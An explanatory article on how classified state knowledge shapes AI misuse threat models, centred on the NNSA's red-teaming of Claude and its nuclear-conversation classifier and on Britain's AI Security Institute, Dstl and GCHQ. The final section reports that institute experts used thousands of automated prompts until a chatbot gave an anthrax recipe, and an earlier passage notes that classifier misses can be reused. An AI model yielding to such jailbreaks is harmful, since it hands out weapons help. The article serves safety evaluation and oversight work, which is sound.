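# Classified and national-security knowledge in government AI threat models

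## What governments know that AI developers do not, and the rules that keep it secret

Government bodies in the United States and Britain test frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, to see how much they could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or break into a computer network. The companies that develop these models also test them, and know them better than any official does. Officials know more about who is trying to cause such harm, what the weapons take to build, and how earlier attempts went wrong. Much of this knowledge is classified, which means that laws or government rules restrict it to people the government has cleared to see it.

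The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, divides the knowledge in the same way. The institute, at that time the American government's AI testing body, expected companies to supply an understanding of what a model can do, and federal agencies to supply "critical context about threats, actors, and scenarios". It also conceded that developers may lack access to the expertise they need, because some of it is closely guarded. Someone therefore has to share knowledge with developers despite restrictions meant to stop it from spreading.

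### The parts of a threat model

A threat model, which requires this knowledge, describes who might cause harm, by what steps, with what resources, and where an AI model would help them.

A threat model starts with an actor. The institute's examples of actors outside any government are a lone person or small group with little expertise, a scientist with a doctorate in a relevant field, and an organised violent group with some money. An AI model might help the beginner a lot but the scientist very little. Actors also differ in intent. Some never attempt an attack because they fear that investigators would trace it to them or because the work looks too hard, and a helpful model could make it look easier. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) lists six attributes that testers should specify in advance: technical sophistication, prior knowledge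 of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang argues that developers routinely leave these implicit.

A threat model also sets out the steps from the first idea to the harm. An AI model usually helps with only some of them. Uplift is how much the model raises someone's chance of causing harm, compared with what they could do without it. It depends on whether the model helps with the hardest step, where most people who try would fail, because help elsewhere does little for someone stuck there. Without the model, they would still have textbooks, search engines and older models, so even a fluent answer to a frightening question may provide no uplift.

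A developer can derive a test fairly directly from its threat model. If it decides that growing a virus is the hardest step for a trained biologist, it can ask volunteers to grow a harmless virus that requires similar skills, let half of them use the AI model, and compare the results. Cheaper tests just put written questions to the model. The threshold is the result at which the developer commits itself to stronger safeguards or to holding the model back. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy, which ties its thresholds to how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of the company's threat scenarios. If the threat model names the wrong step, even a carefully run test will measure help with the wrong thing.

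The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, held workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025. According to its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), companies without realistic information about threats and vulnerabilities have trouble tracing the paths to harm, designing tests, and deciding what result should count as a risk. The workshop participants therefore set aside weapons design and studied the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian plants, where they could make progress without the most highly classified information. That was sensible, but it means that secrecy shaped which threats the companies examined together.

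### Four kinds of state knowledge

Intelligence on who is trying to cause harm, and how capable they are, changes a threat model's starting assumptions about the number of actors, their intent and their resources. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" towards weapons of mass destruction. Settling this requires knowing what such a programme lacks, which an intelligence agency may have on file but a developer has to guess.

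Weapons knowledge changes the steps in a threat model, and especially which step is treated as the hardest. Some of this knowledge is in documents. The rest is tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that nobody has written down, such as how a mixture should look when a reaction is going well, or what to try when the third batch fails for no obvious reason. Developers test models for tacit knowledge. Zhang notes that in August 2025 the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. But written questions can test only the part of a skill that someone has put into words. People who have worked with the materials are better placed than developers to judge whether the remaining part is what stops real weapon makers.

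Knowledge of unpublished software flaws and attack methods helps evaluators judge how much a model adds to what hackers can already do. If a hostile state already has a way into a system, a model that finds the same way in adds little to what that state can do, though it may add a lot for a criminal gang. Unpublished flaws also make better tests, because the model cannot have read the solutions.

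Records of failed or foiled attacks help show how often people try and where they get stuck. Few of these records are public, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute lists the shortage of historical data on chemical and biological attacks among the obstacles to estimating even the risk without AI. A police file on a plot that collapsed because the plotters could not buy an ingredient shows which step stopped people who intended to carry out an attack, which an experiment with paid volunteers cannot quite do.

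### Who holds it

In the United States, several departments hold this knowledge, and most of it lies outside the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is AI companies' usual contact. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it has reason to know about both spying and software flaws. CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its new name in June 2025.

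The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directed the Commerce Department to lead voluntary unclassified testing before a model's release, the Energy Department to lead on nuclear risk, and other agencies to carry out classified testing in their own fields. To coordinate this work, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, formed the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) in November 2024. US agencies and national laboratories join CAISI's tests through the taskforce. More than ten agencies were taking part as of May 2026, according to the current version of NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Executive Order 14409 later gave the NSA a more formal role. Under the order, a model is a "covered frontier model" if the NSA director finds that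 it has passed a classified threshold of hacking ability.

Britain's counterpart to CAISI is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It has both institutional and personal ties to the intelligence agencies. In mid-2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations defend their networks, is part of GCHQ. For weapons expertise, Britain has the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does its chemical and biological defence work at Porton Down in Wiltshire. Dstl's *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons* puts the laboratory's staff at about 4,800. According to Dstl's *A quarter century of chemical weapons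 prevention*, they include analysts who have had to pass a proficiency test every year since 1999 to keep the laboratory's standing with the international chemical weapons inspectorate. Few AI companies could hire people with that experience at short notice.

### Fifty groups: an invented example

How much difference can a secret fact make? Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, offer a way to work it out. They treat the risk of misuse as a product of four factors:

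number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An analyst estimates each factor without AI to get a baseline, then estimates it again with AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same four factors to hacking. The example here counts only successes, not damage, and all its figures are made up.

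Suppose fifty groups want to carry out a certain attack. Each has a 2% chance of attempting it in any year, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 50 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or one per century. Tests then suggest that a new AI model triples the chance of success to 3%, which would raise expected successes to 0.03 a year, or about one every 33 years.

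Suppose an intelligence agency reports that only five such groups exist. The expected number falls tenfold, to 0.001 a year without the model and 0.003 with it, but the model still triples the danger. Suppose instead that there are fifty groups, but a weapons laboratory reports that the model doesn't help with the hardest step, and that its help with other steps raises the chance of success only from 1% to 1.1%. The expected number with the model is then 0.011 a year, and nearly all the uplift disappears.

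| What the analyst believes | Successes a year without the model | With the model | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty groups; success triples | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Five groups; success triples | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Fifty groups; no help with the hardest step | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Five groups; no help with the hardest step | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |

Which fact matters more depends on the threshold. If a developer has promised to withhold any model that more than doubles an attacker's chance of success, the laboratory's finding clears the model and the news about the five groups is irrelevant. If the limit is 0.005 extra successes a year, either fact clears the model. Companies' frameworks are closer to the first kind because, as Murray and colleagues point out, they limit what a model can do rather than the resulting risk. Under such frameworks, knowledge about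 weapons can reverse the decision on a model, while information about the number of terrorists mostly doesn't affect it.

Records of foiled plots would affect the calculation differently, mainly by changing the estimated rate of attempts. Fifty groups, each with a 2% chance of making an attempt in a given year, should produce about ten attempts in a decade. If closed files show thirty, all of them failures, the yearly chance is nearer 6%, and both the baseline and the figure with AI triple. The thirty failures are also weak evidence about the odds of success. If each attempt had a 10% chance of succeeding, all thirty would fail only about 4% of the time, so 10% looks too high. At 1%, all thirty would fail about 74% of the time. The files are therefore consistent with the 1% estimate, but they give little reason to prefer it to 0.5% or 2%.

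The secret inputs may still be wrong. "Only five groups exist" may mean that the agency has found only five, and whether anyone notices the difference depends on who can see the reasoning. Murray and colleagues ran a small test of whether a reviewer would catch errors in their own work. They falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the written reasons for them, and sent the set to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This was one exercise with one reviewer, and that reviewer could read the written reasons, which a developer who receives only a number from an intelligence agency cannot do.

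### Classification, clearance and need to know

American classification rests on the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Officials with classification authority may classify information only if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and they must be able to identify or describe that damage. Information is Confidential if the expected damage is ordinary, Secret if it is serious, and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave". The information must also fall into one of eight categories, including intelligence sources and methods, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. All four kinds of state knowledge can therefore fall within these categories. Britain has its own scale of Official, Secret and Top Secret.

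The order lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that the separate items do not. Assembling scattered facts is one of the things AI models do best, so a government tester could give a model only public material and still get back an answer that the government would want to classify.

The order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone has produced by or for it. A company's private discovery about its own model would normally fall outside. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because a separate law governs them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, and the 1954 act that replaced it kept the category. It takes in all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons and on the production of the special nuclear material in them, unless the government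 has removed the data from the category. The National Academies describe how the Energy Department reads this: such data are "born classified", secret from the moment they exist, without any official's decision and even if the government had no part in creating them. On that reading, a physicist at an AI company who wrote a really good test question about bomb design might have created a state secret, and so might a model that answered it correctly. Company chemists writing questions about nerve agents face no equivalent rule. (There is also a category called Formerly Restricted Data, mostly about how the military would use nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”* cautions that, despite the name, it is still classified.)

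To read a classified file, a person needs a security clearance, which is official permission, granted after vetting, to see information up to a given level. A clearance alone is not enough. The IT Law Wiki lists the conditions for access as eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, which means that cleared people may see only the secrets their work requires. An AI engineer with a Top Secret clearance, for example, may not read files on anthrax without a need to know. For a classified test of an AI model, an agency therefore has to find people who understand the model, hold the clearance and have a documented reason to see that particular weapons file, and there cannot be many such people.

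The order limits overuse of classification. Officials may not classify information to hide an error, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition, and they must not classify it when there is significant doubt about the need to. Authorised holders of a secret who think its classification improper are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, with protection from retribution. Outsiders cannot use this process. They can request the release of a record, for example under the Freedom of Information Act, but cannot argue about what is in it. If an official cannot set an earlier date for declassification, the default term is ten years, by which time the AI model in question will be long obsolete. Officials can extend the term to 25 years, and the order allows longer protection for the identity of human sources and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

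Controlled but unclassified information is a middle tier between secret and public. People without clearances may use it but may not publish it or pass it on freely. This suits work with AI companies, where most staff hold no clearance, but it doesn't help academics who want to check the results. Companies keep a similar tier of their own, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute has encouraged. It suggested that they might publish their general methods and broad categories of actor, and consider limiting detailed scenarios, risk estimates for specific scenarios and information about particular pathogens to a small group.

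### Sources, methods and sanitised versions

An agency that releases a fact often reveals more than it intended. If officials announced the number of groups in the earlier example, members of all five would learn that somebody was watching them, and a sixth group would learn that nobody had noticed it. The watched groups would change their phones and start looking for the informant, and next year's count would be less accurate. Agencies therefore protect their sources (the informant, the tapped line) and their methods (the way of tapping it) even when the fact itself is fairly dull. American officials also presume that the unauthorised disclosure of another government's information damages national security, so a US agency cannot release a British report in its files as if it were its own.

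The usual remedy is to write a sanitised version of the secret report, which American intelligence agencies call a tearline. *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies, defines a tearline as a portion of a report that gives the substance of a more highly classified one without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operations. The writer also removes other protected matter, such as details of covert action or information from a foreign government that has restricted its use. The remaining facts and judgments must be consistent with the original, and the tearline is given a lower classification if possible, or none.

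Someone who needs a tearline can ask for one, explain who will use it and for what, and propose the wording, but the agency that wrote the original has to approve the text. The agency should answer routine requests within seven days and urgent ones within 24 hours. It must justify any refusal, and appeals go to the head of the same agency. Only the heads of intelligence agencies can take an unresolved dispute to the Director of National Intelligence. AI companies have no role in this procedure, and neither does CAISI, which is not an intelligence agency.

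A tearline keeps the claim but removes most of the grounds for believing it. For raw reports of threats inside the United States, ODNI requires agencies to label the source's credibility as "undetermined" or "potentially credible" and to give as much context as they can without exposing the source. This helps, but a developer still could not tell whether the figure of five groups came from years of intercepted messages or from one biased informant.

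Weapons knowledge is harder to share than intelligence from a secret source, because the information itself is dangerous. Officials can remove an informant's name from a report and still leave something useful, but they cannot tell a company which step of a weapons programme is the hardest without also telling anyone else who obtains the document. They can say that the model does not help with that step without naming it, in which case the company has to take their word. Or they can translate what they know into something less revealing, such as a list of signs that a conversation is becoming dangerous. The NNSA did this when it drew up a list of nuclear risk indicators for Anthropic.

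## Nuclear weapons: the US nuclear agency's tests of Claude

The indicator list came out of a partnership between the NNSA and Anthropic. To find out whether Claude would help someone build a nuclear weapon, the agency's specialists red-teamed it, meaning they tried to make it do harm as an adversary would. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, which broke the news in November 2024, reports that they began that April with Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's main account of the project gives the same month, but its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report published with the model) dates the formal partnership to February 2024. Perhaps the two sides signed in February and started testing in April.

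Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a Top Secret environment before. It prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. The Top Secret setting mattered because a specialist who typed a test question into the public version of Claude could be sending Restricted Data to a company's servers, where uncleared engineers might see it in a log. Inside a Top Secret system, the specialist can ask anything, and the questions and answers stay there. But uncleared engineers, who may know the model best, cannot read the conversations in which it went wrong.

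The pilot was due to run until February 2025, which gave the NNSA time to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. Anthropic had released that model in June 2024, so the agency would still be testing it months later. Tests done after a model's launch can improve the safeguards on later models, but they cannot affect the decision to release the model being tested.

Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA found, but told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. This plan is hard to reconcile with keeping the results secret, unless the company meant lessons about how to set up such tests.

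### What the agency passed on

After a year of testing, the two sides turned to safeguards. The NNSA drew up a list of indicators to distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, probably as controlled but unclassified information. Anthropic has described the list but not reproduced it. People can use such a list without knowing the secrets behind it, just as a bank clerk can learn the signs of money laundering without learning which gangs the police are watching or how the police know about them.

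Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations with Claude as harmful or benign while they are going on. Anthropic needed conversations to test it, but neither side could share real ones, because the NNSA had secrets to keep and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. The NNSA therefore supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic generated hundreds more from them. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two sides repeated the process. The company announced the result on 21 August 2025.

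The NNSA's specialists thus used their secret knowledge twice, first to choose the indicators and then to judge the labels, without having to explain themselves either time. Anthropic got less from the tests of Claude, which the Opus 4.6 system card says provide it with only "high-level metrics and guidance". By that description, the specialists' questions, Claude's answers, and the reasons any answer was dangerous all stayed with the government. Anthropic runs no nuclear-related tests of Claude in-house, so it has no results of its own to compare with the agency's.

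Under this arrangement, a company can't easily adapt when users find a new way to ask for something dangerous. Because it has only a list of signs and doesn't know why the thing is dangerous, it must go back to the agency for a new list, which it may not get.

The number of labels the NNSA can check is probably also limited, because even a verdict without an explanation reveals some information. If the agency tells Anthropic that a prompt Anthropic thought was harmless is harmful, someone could compare that prompt with similar ones and begin to infer which information is sensitive. A few hundred verdicts may be safe enough, but officials might want to classify a compilation of a few hundred thousand.

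### What the test figures can support

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* carries a correction explaining that the remaining 5.2% were harmful conversations the classifier missed, not harmless ones it flagged. Overall, 96.2% of the classifier's labels were correct, which headlines reported as "96% accuracy".

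Anthropic put the number of test prompts at "hundreds", and FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put it at more than 300. Anthropic did not publish how many were harmless, but the number can be estimated from its error rates. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the overall error rate of 3.8% equals the 5.2% miss rate on harmful prompts multiplied by the share of prompts that were harmful. That share is therefore 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 73%, which means that roughly 220 of 300 prompts were harmful and 80 were harmless.

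A clean record on 80 harmless prompts is encouraging, but it is a short record. Let p be the true rate of false alarms. If the prompts are independent of one another, the chance that n harmless prompts all pass without a false alarm is

(1 − p)^n

Solving for the p that makes this expression equal 0.05 gives the highest false-alarm rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time. For small values of p, the answer is close to 3/n, which statisticians use as a 95% upper bound. With n at 80, the bound is just under 4%. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 27 harmless nuclear conversations would still have had about a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score on this test. Anthropic took the result to suggest that its system would not flag legitimate teaching, medical or research discussions, but 80 prompts are too few to support that conclusion. To show with the same confidence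 that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need a clean record on 3,000 harmless prompts.

The 94.8% detection rate is a more precise estimate because the test had a larger number of harmful prompts. With 220 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 91% to 97%.

If anything, these ranges make the test look better than it was. They are calculated as if the prompts were a random sample of what users write, but Anthropic generated the prompts from examples that the NNSA had chosen. It later acknowledged that they were clear cases of harmful and benign exchanges, while real traffic proved "more complex and surprising". Anthropic did not specify whether the final figures came from new prompts or from ones it had already used to adjust the classifier. According to Axios, the company used synthetic prompts for both training and testing.

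The misses matter more if they follow a pattern. The classifier probably fails regularly on certain ways of asking, and a person who finds one can keep using it. If the misses were random, someone who asked three harmful questions would get all three past the classifier about once in 7,000 tries (0.052 × 0.052 × 0.052).

### Rare conversations

Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose one conversation in a million is concerning, and a filter detects 95% of those but also flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of a billion conversations, 1,000 are concerning, and the filter catches 950 of them. It also flags about a million harmless ones, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. Reviewers who had to read every flagged conversation would soon stop expecting to find anything.

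This case is too pessimistic in one respect, because most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with nuclear matters, and a filter that looks for signs of weapons work should almost never flag them. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 touches on nuclear matters, all the concerning ones are among these, and the filter never flags anything else. Only 99,000 harmless conversations could then be flagged by mistake. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the filter flags about 100 of them, and nine in ten of all its flags are correct. At 3.7%, near the upper bound from Anthropic's test, it flags about 3,700 of them, and only one in five of all its flags is correct.

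| Harmless conversations that the filter might flag | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 999,999,000 | 0.1% | 950 | about 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| All 999,999,000 | 0.0001% | 950 | about 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Only the 99,000 on nuclear matters | 3.7% | 950 | about 3,700 | 1 in 5 |
| Only the 99,000 on nuclear matters | 0.1% | 950 | about 100 | 9 in 10 |

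Anthropic's published figures are consistent with either a very good classifier or a rather poor one. Its quality depends on how often it raises false alarms in live use and how often people ask Claude about building a nuclear weapon.

In early deployment, Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarises flagged conversations and reviews several of them together, classed them as harmless. So the company does not rely on the classifier alone, and a mediocre first filter may be good enough if the next step takes few resources. The episode also showed that a big news story can set off many false alarms at once, which violates the 3/n rule's assumption that they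 happen independently.

The evidence that the classifier catches real misuse is weaker. Some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts as part of their routine work, and it identified those prompts. An accidental blind test like this is better evidence than a planned demonstration. But the testers worked for Anthropic, and the company did not report how many prompts they sent or how many the classifier missed. It also gave no example of the classifier catching an outside user with harmful intent. No one can count the harmful conversations the classifier missed in live traffic, because they were not flagged for review.

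Nuclear secrecy does not explain most of these gaps. Anthropic could publish the number of harmless test prompts, or the share of flags that its reviewers upheld, without revealing anything about weapons. It may have other reasons to withhold some figures. For example, knowing what percentage of traffic it monitors could help people planning misuse.

### Whether knowledge is the obstacle

The basic science of nuclear weapons is about eighty years old, and a good deal of it is available in libraries. If something other than knowledge stops people from building these weapons, a model that explains the physics provides little uplift, and filtering its explanations prevents little harm.

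The nuclear security experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted held a similar view. The Forum held its workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, and its January 2026 update identifies access to high-quality nuclear material, rather than hazardous knowledge, as the main bottleneck for a malicious actor. It suggests that testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites may therefore do more good than focusing on what AI models can do. Accordingly, the experts worried that a model might combine scattered public facts about a site to reveal its weak points, help plan an attack, or write convincing false messages to deceive the staff.

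The Forum has proposed developing tests for these problems that use no sensitive or classified information. Companies will still face some secrecy, because the details of a plant's guards and alarms are often sensitive or classified too. But civilian specialists without a weapons clearance can teach an AI company something about the theft of nuclear material, while they could teach it very little about weapons design.

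The NNSA's indicators concern weapons development, so they could miss someone who is studying the routines of a storage site and never mentions a weapon. A filter for such conversations would be harder to build, because the Forum found it difficult to identify knowledge in this field that is harmful on its own. For example, a thief and a job applicant could ask the same question about shift patterns or delivery times.

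Still, how much knowledge matters depends on who is trying to build a weapon. A small terrorist group that cannot obtain fissile material cannot build one, however much physics it learns. A government with reactors and trained staff may be able to produce the material but lack engineering experience. Governments have spent years and large sums trying to build a weapon from the same public physics, and some have failed. At the time of the Opus 4.6 release, Anthropic's safety policy had one threshold for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and a higher one for state programmes with moderate resources. The company also measured a model's help against the tools available in 2023, so help with textbook physics should not have counted.

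The objection that the science is old is much weaker at the higher threshold, where the NNSA's knowledge should also help most. Yet little of that knowledge seems to have reached Anthropic. In the system card for Opus 4.6, two years into the partnership, Anthropic wrote that it had a limited understanding of the threat actors and the relevant capabilities, "partly because of information access restrictions". This passage covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, so it is not specifically about the NNSA. But all the evidence that Anthropic published in the card for ruling out the higher threshold was biological. For nuclear weapons, the company stated who does the testing and that the results are not public.

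Anthropic argues for the arrangement on the grounds that nuclear information is too sensitive for a private company to assess the risk alone, and that nuclear conversations are rare but carry high stakes. Both are good reasons to involve the NNSA, but they do not help an outsider judge what the tests found. Whether the specialists found that Claude could give real help to a weapons programme or nothing beyond what a physics student could look up, the two sides could still have produced a list and a filter, and the public would have seen the same thing. The filter is at most weak evidence that the tests found something worrying, since a cautious company might build one regardless.

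Both organisations also had an interest in presenting the project as a success, and Anthropic did not mention any outside reviewer with a security clearance. The claim would have been easier to trust if one such reviewer had had access to the test questions and been free to publish a one-page opinion.

### Other developers, and the events of 2026

Anthropic offered its approach to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that those companies could easily implement the tool. The software may well be easy to implement, but the list and the checking come from the NNSA, and Anthropic itself proposes that other developers build their safeguards in partnership with the agency. A developer that lets the public download its model also cannot make anyone run the filter. In its January 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum mentioned classifiers among the safeguards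 that companies could apply, but it named no company that had taken up the list, and it is unclear whether any has.

Anthropic issued a new version of its safety policy soon afterwards, on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the company removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation. They suggest that it may have come to regard these risks as unlikely to lead to catastrophe. If they are right, Anthropic had moved some way towards the sceptical view of its own nuclear work, though it could still keep the classifier as a cheap precaution. The change also meant that an alarming result from the NNSA would no longer count towards any threshold in the policy.

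Three days later, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to fire weapons without human involvement, and the Pentagon insisted on unrestricted lawful use. The nuclear tests were not part of this dispute, but the order also covered the Energy Department, which stood to lose more than the red-teaming. Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

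A week after the order, Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. President Trump had given agencies six months to phase these out, a period that would have ended in late August. It is unclear whether the tests of Claude continued after the review. A dispute over military contracts had put them in doubt, although neither side had complained about the tests themselves.

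In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card for two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its summary of findings covers chemical and biological risks and autonomy risks (the dangers of AI systems that act on their own), but has no entry for nuclear weapons. The new policy would explain that omission even if the NNSA were still testing, so it doesn't show whether the partnership has ended. Anthropic can keep running the classifier without the agency's help, but it would have no one with the clearance to tell it whether a list drawn up from tests of its 2024 models still covers what the newer ones can do.

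## Britain's AI Security Institute, Porton Down and GCHQ

In the nuclear tests of Claude, the weapons experts and the model experts worked for different organisations and could tell each other little. Britain has tried to bring the two kinds of expert closer together. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) hires machine learning researchers from companies and universities and other staff from the intelligence agencies, and it works with government laboratories that hold secret knowledge. It also publishes a lot, so outsiders can see more of its results than of the NNSA's.

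### A civilian institute with security partners

According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute goes back to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. That year the government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Its advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser, and AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, so security officials were advising on the work before the institute existed.

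On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced a partnership with Dstl, the defence laboratory that does its chemical and biological work at Porton Down.

The AI Security Institute has roughly 100 employees, who come from British intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, according to The New York Times. The institute says its technical staff come from industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories, and it mentions the "national security community" only when describing its policy, operations and strategy teams. If that description is complete, most of the people who run the tests came from outside the national security community, and former security officials mainly help decide what to test and whom to tell about the results.

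The best-known recruit from the agencies was Adam Beaumont, the former GCHQ official who was interim director in mid-2026. Henry de Zoete had replaced him by early September. By 30 November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In July Burnham broke up the science department that housed the institute, and a new AI Taskforce that reports directly to the prime minister took responsibility for the institute, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026).

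Some posts at the AI Security Institute require a high level of security clearance. In summer 2026 it advertised for someone to test AI models that design proteins and other biological molecules. The advert, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, requires the successful applicant to obtain SC clearance, needed for regular access to Secret material, and then Developed Vetting, needed for regular access to Top Secret material. The institute sponsors applicants through both, so it can hire a scientist from a university and get them cleared afterwards. But SC clearance normally requires five years' residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting typically around ten, which rules out many of the world's computational biologists, including many who already work in London.

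According to the same advert, the institute generally requires a basic check for everyone and higher clearance only for certain roles. So it probably has some of the same internal divisions that separate Anthropic from the NNSA. A cleared virologist who has read a secret file on a weapons programme cannot discuss it with an uncleared engineer, even if the engineer is writing the test.

### What Dstl and GCHQ can add

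The AI Security Institute gives a short official account of what it gets from its partners in *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025. It lists the NCSC, Dstl, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the "national security community", and says these partnerships give it "deep insight into existing threats".

The agenda gives the most detail on hacking. The institute works with the NCSC and the Laboratory for AI Security Research to identify scenarios in which AI could cause serious harm. Its researchers then work out what a model would need to do in each scenario and how much expertise a person would need to get that help from it. They use this to build tests, and by May 2025 they had more than 80 automated ones, the hardest of which required roughly a security expert's skills. Because automated tests often understate what a model can do, teams of hacking and AI specialists also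 work with the model directly to find the least human help it needs to finish a task.

This process uses the agencies' knowledge mainly at the start, in the choice of scenarios. What they contribute there has to be inferred. From intercepted messages and from helping organisations under attack, GCHQ and the NCSC should know which attackers are active, which jobs those attackers find difficult, and which of their moves defenders usually notice. The main change ministers expect is in what attackers find difficult. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *Open Letter to Businesses on AI Cyber Threats*, told companies that the most serious attacks had for years relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI models were becoming able to do work that used to require rare expertise. Estimating how much that matters requires knowing how many less skilled gangs would attack if they could,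 and the agencies are more likely to know this than anyone at an AI company.

The NCSC could also help judge whether a test is realistic, because its staff investigate real break-ins. In spring 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network far faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours. If the simulated network had weaker alarms than real company networks have, the result overstates the danger.

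In November 2026 hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, and Prime Minister Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it. Outsiders so far have only his statement as evidence, but investigators with the system's logs can test the claim. If it holds up, they will have a real case to compare with the simulations.

Much less information is available on chemical and biological weapons, because the research agenda omits the institute's work on "Dual-use Science", its name for scientific abilities that could serve both good and harmful ends. A footnote states this exclusion. According to the job advert, the institute values experience at Dstl or the Ministry of Defence. The chemical and biological team plans to work more closely with the security services over the coming year. Neither the agenda nor the advert specifies what Dstl does for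 the institute.

The institute has a partnership with Porton Down and probably uses it partly to check whether chatbots' answers are correct. In May 2026 reporters from The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. It refused at first, but after the experts' software sent it thousands of automated prompts, it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. This proved that the chatbot's safeguards could fail, but not that the recipe would work. A wrong recipe would give a terrorist no uplift and might waste their time. A scientist who has handled the organism for defence research could probably tell quickly whether the recipe was right.

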